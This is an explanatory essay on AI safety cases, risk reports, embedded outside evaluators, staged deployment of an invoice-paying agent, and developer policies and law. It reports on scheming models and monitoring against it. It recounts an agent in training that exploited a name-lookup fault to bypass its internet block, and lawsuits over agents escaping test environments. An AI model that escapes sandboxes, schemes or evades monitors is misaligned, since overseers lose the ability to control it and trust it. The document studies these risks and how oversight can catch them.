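Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubts that safety cases will do much to control the most dangerous AI, partly because he thinks companies are unlikely to produce good enough ones in time. If AI that outperforms the best human experts arrives within four years, he puts the chance that companies will manage to produce a high-assurance safety case at under 20%. Such a case might have to show that a company poses an existential risk of less than 0.25% over its whole lifetime.

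Such a case would have to show that the company could protect its model from the most capable government hackers. It would also have to rule out scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. Greenblatt could imagine very favourable evidence reducing his estimate of the chance of scheming to around 3%. To reach 0.25%, the company would then need to cut the risk by a further factor of 12, for instance through monitoring and restrictions. He thinks there is perhaps a 40% chance that even a tenfold reduction would be infeasible at a cost the company could bear. These figures are personal judgements, but the target would still be hard to reach under considerably more optimistic estimates. He also expects companies that cannot make the case to continue anyway, because a pause of several years would leave them far behind their competitors.

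Greenblatt's other objection, in Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, is that researchers who have to make a case for safety will start thinking like advocates, especially if the company will go ahead whatever they find. He would rather companies published the evidence for and against risk, including incidents, interviews with employees and gaps in what they know. These reports wouldn't have to reach a conclusion about the level of risk.

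Supporters of safety cases reply that the developer should bear the burden of proof. When evidence is scarce, readers may take a report that finds no compelling sign of danger as permission to proceed, whereas they would see a developer's failure to argue for safety as a reason to stop. Greenblatt agrees about the burden of proof but expects developers to respond with bad safety cases. He suggests that a company could include its safety case in the risk report for others to criticise.

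Buhl and colleagues say that writing out an argument exposes flaws in its reasoning. They accept that developers can make only rudimentary safety cases today and will probably need research breakthroughs to make safety cases for future systems. They also acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

Calling the document a risk report, as Anthropic does, may not change its writers' incentives. The February section on automated research still argued for a conclusion, and counting the missing answer as a no favoured it. Claims that an outsider could disprove if they were wrong are a better protection against one-sided writing. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims of this kind, so it is too early to talk of auditing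 them.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state their safety claims and that outside evaluators working inside the company try to verify or falsify them. Apollo, which studies scheming, began a trial of this approach at OpenAI in November 2026. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo is examining four claims: that training did not encourage scheming, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. A single clear example could refute any of the first three.

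### What independence requires

A reviewer can refute a claim only with access to the relevant evidence. Outside evaluators used to receive a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that these late tests could not have caught problems like the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also reveal little about the company's own monitoring or its response to warnings.

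The reviewer must also be free to publish what it finds. In early 2026, METR assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not make such an operation hard to shut down. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) discloses the compromises involved. No company had the right to approve the public report, but each could withdraw without the public knowing until it approved the use of its private information. METR depends on good working relationships with these companies, and it set a fairly high bar for challenging their redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, but readers cannot tell how much these choices affected the report.

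Companies agreed to give reviewers more access later in the year, although Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. A Ukrainian news report by Dmytro Syzov (Сизов), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), sets out the terms. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The arrangements differ considerably:

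| Arrangement | What the reviewers can see | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report | The unredacted report and answers to more than two dozen questions | Anthropic could redact the review or veto it altogether |
| METR's four-company pilot | Each company's most capable internal models, with their raw reasoning, and other private information | Companies could redact their own information or withdraw silently, but could not block the public report |
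| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Internal tools, at roughly the level of Anthropic's own risk teams | Anthropic has no veto and can redact only narrow, agreed categories; METR can say whether it thinks a redaction is justified |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

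Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and can publicly explain the limits of their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether the company's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception. Mowshowitz welcomes these projects but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal, so readers will at least know that something is missing.

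Redactions can force the public to rely largely on the reviewer's judgment. Anthropic had the right to redact any private information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

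Reviewers also need to be financially independent of the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled funding system and no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

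Reviewers' personal ties to AI companies matter too. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not, partly because some of its staff have close friends at AI companies and it shares a building with some of those companies' employees. METR disclosed both facts itself. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. The last criticism applies to any voluntary arrangement, because an AI company that invites reviewers in can usually decline to invite them back. Bank examiners are in a stronger position, since a bank cannot send them away when it dislikes their findings.

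The invoice company could avoid some of these problems by letting its insurer choose the auditor. The insurer would pay for some of the agent's mistakes, so it has good reason to want them found. The company should also agree in advance that the auditor's full findings will go to its board as well as to the manager who wants to launch the agent.

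## Deciding on deployment and keeping the assurance valid

The invoice company can launch its agent in stages. It can first let the agent only read invoices, then pay small sums, then pay large ones, adding each permission when the evidence for it is strong enough.

### Matching evidence to permissions

How much evidence a permission needs depends mostly on what a mistake would cost and whether anyone could undo it. There is no accepted standard for agents, but a reasonable match would be:

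| Permission | Example | Evidence that could justify it | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | Look up a purchase order | A proof or inspection showing that the agent cannot send data out | An instruction to keep data private |
| Reversible actions | Match an invoice to an order in the accounts | A failure profile, and a tested way to undo each change | A low error rate with no record of the changes |
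| Irreversible actions with approval | Pay a supplier after a clerk agrees | A reviewed safety case, with attack tests and evidence that the clerk catches the agent's own errors | Tests of the agent without the clerk |
| Irreversible actions without approval | Pay a small invoice automatically | All of the above, and a proved cap on losses | Any number of clean tests or failed attacks |

Even reading can cause harm. An agent that can see suppliers' bank details and open web pages could leak the details by including them in a web address. Whether an action is reversible can also change over time. The company can easily correct a record this week, but not after its accountants have used it in a tax return.

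The cap in the last row limits the damage from failures that nobody predicted. Suppose the enforcement layer allows at most $10,000 of unapproved payments a day. If someone compares the payments with genuine invoices every evening, the company can lose at most $10,000 before it notices a problem. If someone checks only once every five working days, it can lose up to $50,000. This limit does not depend on how often attacks succeed, but it does require the checker to recognise a bad payment.

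### A staged release for the invoice agent

With invented limits, the release might have four stages:

| Stage | Limits | Evidence needed to advance | Event that forces a step back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shadow mode | The agent proposes payments, and clerks pay every invoice as before | One month (17,000 invoices) with at most one wrong proposal | None, since the agent cannot pay |
| 2. Trial | 50 payments a day, up to $1,000 each, all approved by a clerk | 3,000 payments that all match the bank's records | A payment missing from the enforcement layer's log |
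| 3. Full volume | Invoices up to $100,000, all approved by a clerk | Three months in which the clerk catches all 300 planted errors | Two wrong payments within three months, or two missed planted errors |
| 4. Partial autonomy | As in stage 3, but invoices under $200 need no approval, up to $10,000 a day | – | A theft through an unapproved payment |

Each stage tests something the previous one could not. Shadow mode shows how the agent handles real invoices, and the company can later plant any wrong proposals as test errors for the clerk. The trial tests the real bank connection while the sums are small. Only full volume shows how carefully a clerk works through 800 approvals a day.

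The fourth stage needs a different safety claim. Suppose 20,000 of the 200,000 annual invoices are under $200. If the agent gets up to 3 in 10,000 wrong and no clerk checks them, it could make six wrong payments a year, which is over the target of one. Those six would cost at most $1,200. The other 180,000 invoices would still go through the clerk, with an expected 0.54 wrong payments a year at $20,000 each, or $10,800. The total of $12,000 is within the company's budget of $20,000. The company could therefore replace its limit on the number of wrong payments with a limit on their cost, but it should do so before entering the stage, not after the agent has missed the old target.

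The company also has to choose a rule for scaling back the deployment that bad luck alone is unlikely to trigger. Even an agent that meets the target will often make a wrong payment in a given year, so a single mistake is weak evidence that anything has changed. Two mistakes within three months are stronger evidence. If mistakes are independent, an agent that meets the target will make two or more in under 3% of quarters, while one that averages 12 a year will do so in 80% of quarters.

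The company has proved that a payment to an account missing from the register is impossible, so even one such payment means that an assumption in the proof is false. The company should stop all payments until it finds out which assumption is false.

### What invalidates a safety case

Any change to the agent or its surroundings can make part of the case out of date. Knowing which part saves the company from repeating everything:

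| Change | What it puts in doubt | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A new model version | The error rate, the failure profile and the attack results | All three sets of tests, but not the proof about the enforcement layer |
| A new tool, such as a web browser | The list of ways to reach the bank or send data out | The hazard analysis, the proof's assumptions and the attack tests |
| A new type of user, such as small suppliers who send scans | The match between test invoices and live ones | Error tests on the new invoices, then shadow mode for those invoices only |
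| A newly published attack | The claim that the testers were as good as real thieves | The attack tests, with the new method |
| Fewer clerks | The share of errors that the clerk misses | The planted errors |

At two minutes a run, 100 copies of the agent can process 10,000 test invoices in under three and a half hours, so the company can run these tests on a new model version overnight. Hiring skilled people to attack the agent costs much more, which is a reason to accept new versions a few times a year rather than every week. If a new version fails, the company can keep using the old one until the developer withdraws it.

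Repeated tests should compare failure rates rather than single answers. Huo and colleagues also suggest metamorphic testing, which checks a relation between two runs. For example, reordering the lines of an invoice should not change the payment. Such a test can reveal an error even when nobody has worked out the correct answer. They add that developers often read an agent's trajectories while fixing a problem but rarely turn what they learn into an automatic test, so the same fault can return unnoticed.

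### Dynamic safety cases

Some changes happen unannounced, such as clerks getting tired or suppliers gradually changing their habits. A dynamic safety case therefore links claims and assumptions to live measurements, each with a limit. When a measurement crosses its limit, software marks the linked claim and every claim that depends on it as unsupported, and alerts the person responsible. Cârlan and colleagues (2024) proposed such a system for advanced models in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*, drawing on methods from driverless cars.

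In the invoice case, the proof assumes that the enforcement layer is the only route to the bank. The company could check this every evening by comparing the layer's log with the bank statement. A payment that appears only on the statement would undermine the claim about unregistered accounts and the main claim that depends on it. The company could also record how long the clerk takes over each approval. If the typical time falls from 30 seconds to four, the clerk has probably stopped reading.

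Some measurements reveal a problem only slowly. Suppose the company plants 25 errors a month, and the clerk's miss rate rises from 1% to 5%. The chance of seeing at least one miss in a month rises from 22% to 72%, so the company would need several months of results to be confident that the clerk had become less careful. The software also monitors only what someone has set it up to monitor, so a dynamic case still needs people to look for new hazards.

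An incident at OpenAI in September 2026 shows how much depends on the response to an alarm. OpenAI's research models were supposed to have no internet access, but on 20 September an agent in training exploited a fault in the system that matches internet names to addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a monitor detected the activity within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but stopping the work took two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers.

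At 100 payments an hour, the invoice agent could make 250 payments in two and a half hours, so the alarm should stop payments automatically and leave a person to decide when to resume them. OpenAI's system now pauses the work if a research model reaches the internet, and it can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to do so.

The company must also find out what happened while the assumption was false. ITHome's Chinese news report *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) describes OpenAI guidelines for training runs, under which developers should make it easy to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as writing or grading data, so that they can remove its effects. The invoice company would similarly need a list of every payment since the last successful check.

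### The precedent of driverless cars

Driverless taxis are the nearest precedent for releasing an AI system that can do irreversible harm. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023) describes the safety case of the American operator Waymo. Its main claim is an "absence of unreasonable risk", rather than an absence of crashes, for a particular system in stated operating conditions. It covers hazards from the vehicle's design, its driving and the running of the service. Waymo published its method but not all the evidence, so an outsider cannot check the conclusion from the document alone.

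Waymo released its driverless service in stages. California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and serving the public. In San Francisco, Waymo carried its employees without a driver in 2022, then selected members of the public. It opened the service to everyone in 2024 and began taking passengers on freeways in 2025.

Testing before release could not have shown that self-driving cars would kill fewer people than human drivers do. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated that showing this would take 275 million miles of driving without a death. They got this figure by applying the 3/*n* rule to the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

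Data from live use could be enough to assess less extreme harm. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, studied 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. They found 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had on similar roads. The uncertainty range was wide, from 39% to 99%, but even the low end would be a substantial improvement. The mileage was too small to establish whether the cars also reduced deaths.

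Live use also exposed failures that a good average can hide. In autumn 2025, school officials in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times. Some of these incidents happened after a software update meant to prevent them. Waymo recalled the software in December.

A worse failure ended a competitor's driverless service. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over, which is normally the safe response to a crash. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, later stopped funding the service.

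The comparison with Waymo understates how hard it is to detect an AI agent's failures. Serious crashes are hard to miss, and the police keep records of those involving human drivers, but a wrong payment may stay hidden until a supplier complains. The company has to build a way to detect failures before it can learn from live use as Waymo did.

### What AI developers promise

The deployment decision is harder for the companies that build the models, because they release one system for many uses. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place. Version 3, from February 2026, dropped that commitment.

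Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers whose models reach certain levels of capability make a "strong argument" that the models will not cause or enable a catastrophe. One such level covers models that have wide access inside an AI company and could plausibly sabotage its work. The argument, which is close to a safety case, might combine restrictions on the model, monitoring, tests showing that the model could not commit sabotage unnoticed, and evidence that it has no tendency to deceive. However, these are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

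Some of Anthropic's promises depend on its competitors. It will require a strong argument, and delay development and deployment as needed, if it has or is about to have a model that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also aims to follow its recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Whatever competitors do, it promises to publish a risk report every three to six months. If a decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

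Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that one company's pause does little for safety if less careful competitors carry on. Williams and Freund find this persuasive in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. They note that the old policy already let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was not matching them. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, since doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. The new risk reports cover some models that the public cannot use, and Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It also promised to make a serious effort to match a competitor's more effective safeguards if the cost is comparable.

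They also describe the drawbacks of the change. The old commitment made it embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards. If Anthropic instead reports that a risk is unacceptable and defends the release anyway, that will attract less attention. Anthropic used to promise that once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, the company would make an "affirmative case" that it had dealt with the risks. It no longer promises this. Other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Anthropic also still largely judges itself. For example, its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met a goal for internal red-teaming almost three months early, based on its own comparison with outside testers.

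Williams and Freund conclude that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company would not keep. That is reasonable, but a safety case protects people only if a failed case stops the release. Under its current policy, Anthropic promises to stop a release only in certain competitive situations, such as when it is clearly ahead.

Anthropic can still choose to pause releases. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in November that the company had activated part of its policy. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reported that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. This is evidence against the fear that Anthropic would never pause without a binding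 promise, but the company can end a voluntary pause whenever it decides to.

OpenAI's rules have a similar weakness. Its *Preparedness Framework* rules out releasing a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At the "Critical" level, the safeguards must also be in place during development. But when OpenAI updated the framework in 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company might release a model with a critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cyberattacks.

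In its November 2026 account of its safeguards, OpenAI divides a model's life into research, use by employees and public release. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move, much as the invoice agent must before each stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust training alone to make a model behave. Employees then use the model with access to the internet, internal messages and source code, so isolation protects less and OpenAI depends more on filters, monitoring and the model's own behaviour. For public release, OpenAI adds outside testing of the most capable models and investigates suspicious users.

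This account describes practice rather than a binding promise, but EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI has delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety standards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the extra computing cost of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI does not publish the full argument behind each review, so outsiders cannot tell how strong the evidence had to be.

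Both companies now want common rules. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for legislation. OpenAI wants developers to show that their safeguards are adequate at each of a series of agreed thresholds before they go further. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the proposal does not yet specify where the first threshold should be or how a developer would pass it.

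### What the law requires

As of December 2026, no general law in the European Union, in California or at the US federal level requires developers to produce a safety case by that name. The EU comes closest. Among general-purpose models, its AI Act imposes the strictest duties on those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has this risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Developers of these models must test them, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers who break these rules.

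Developers can show that they comply by signing the EU's Code of Practice. Before releasing a model, a signatory must write a report that justifies accepting the model's systemic risks and identifies conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Both are essential parts of a safety case, although the code does not require a structured breakdown of claims and evidence. Signatories must also keep the report current. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* says that OpenAI will consider at least every six months whether its reports on its most capable models need updating. OpenAI must revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration increases the risk.

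California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model, and report serious incidents to the state. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The act does not require them to show that a risk is below any particular level. The state can also sue after something has gone wrong. EconoTimes reported that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped from test environments, and asked the court to order safeguards.

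Congress has not passed a general law on the safety of advanced AI. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked in September for a law that would include independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations that a model must pass before release. Federal agencies can restrict a model through other powers, such as export controls, but those powers do not define what evidence of safety a developer must produce. Buhl and colleagues suggested in 2024 that governments consider using safety cases to check compliance with future rules.

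Most of these duties fall on the developer of the invoice agent's model, not on the company that rents it. Paying invoices is also not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes hiring and credit scoring. Ordinary law still requires the company to protect any personal data in its supplier records, and if its agent pays a thief, the company will usually still owe the supplier the money.
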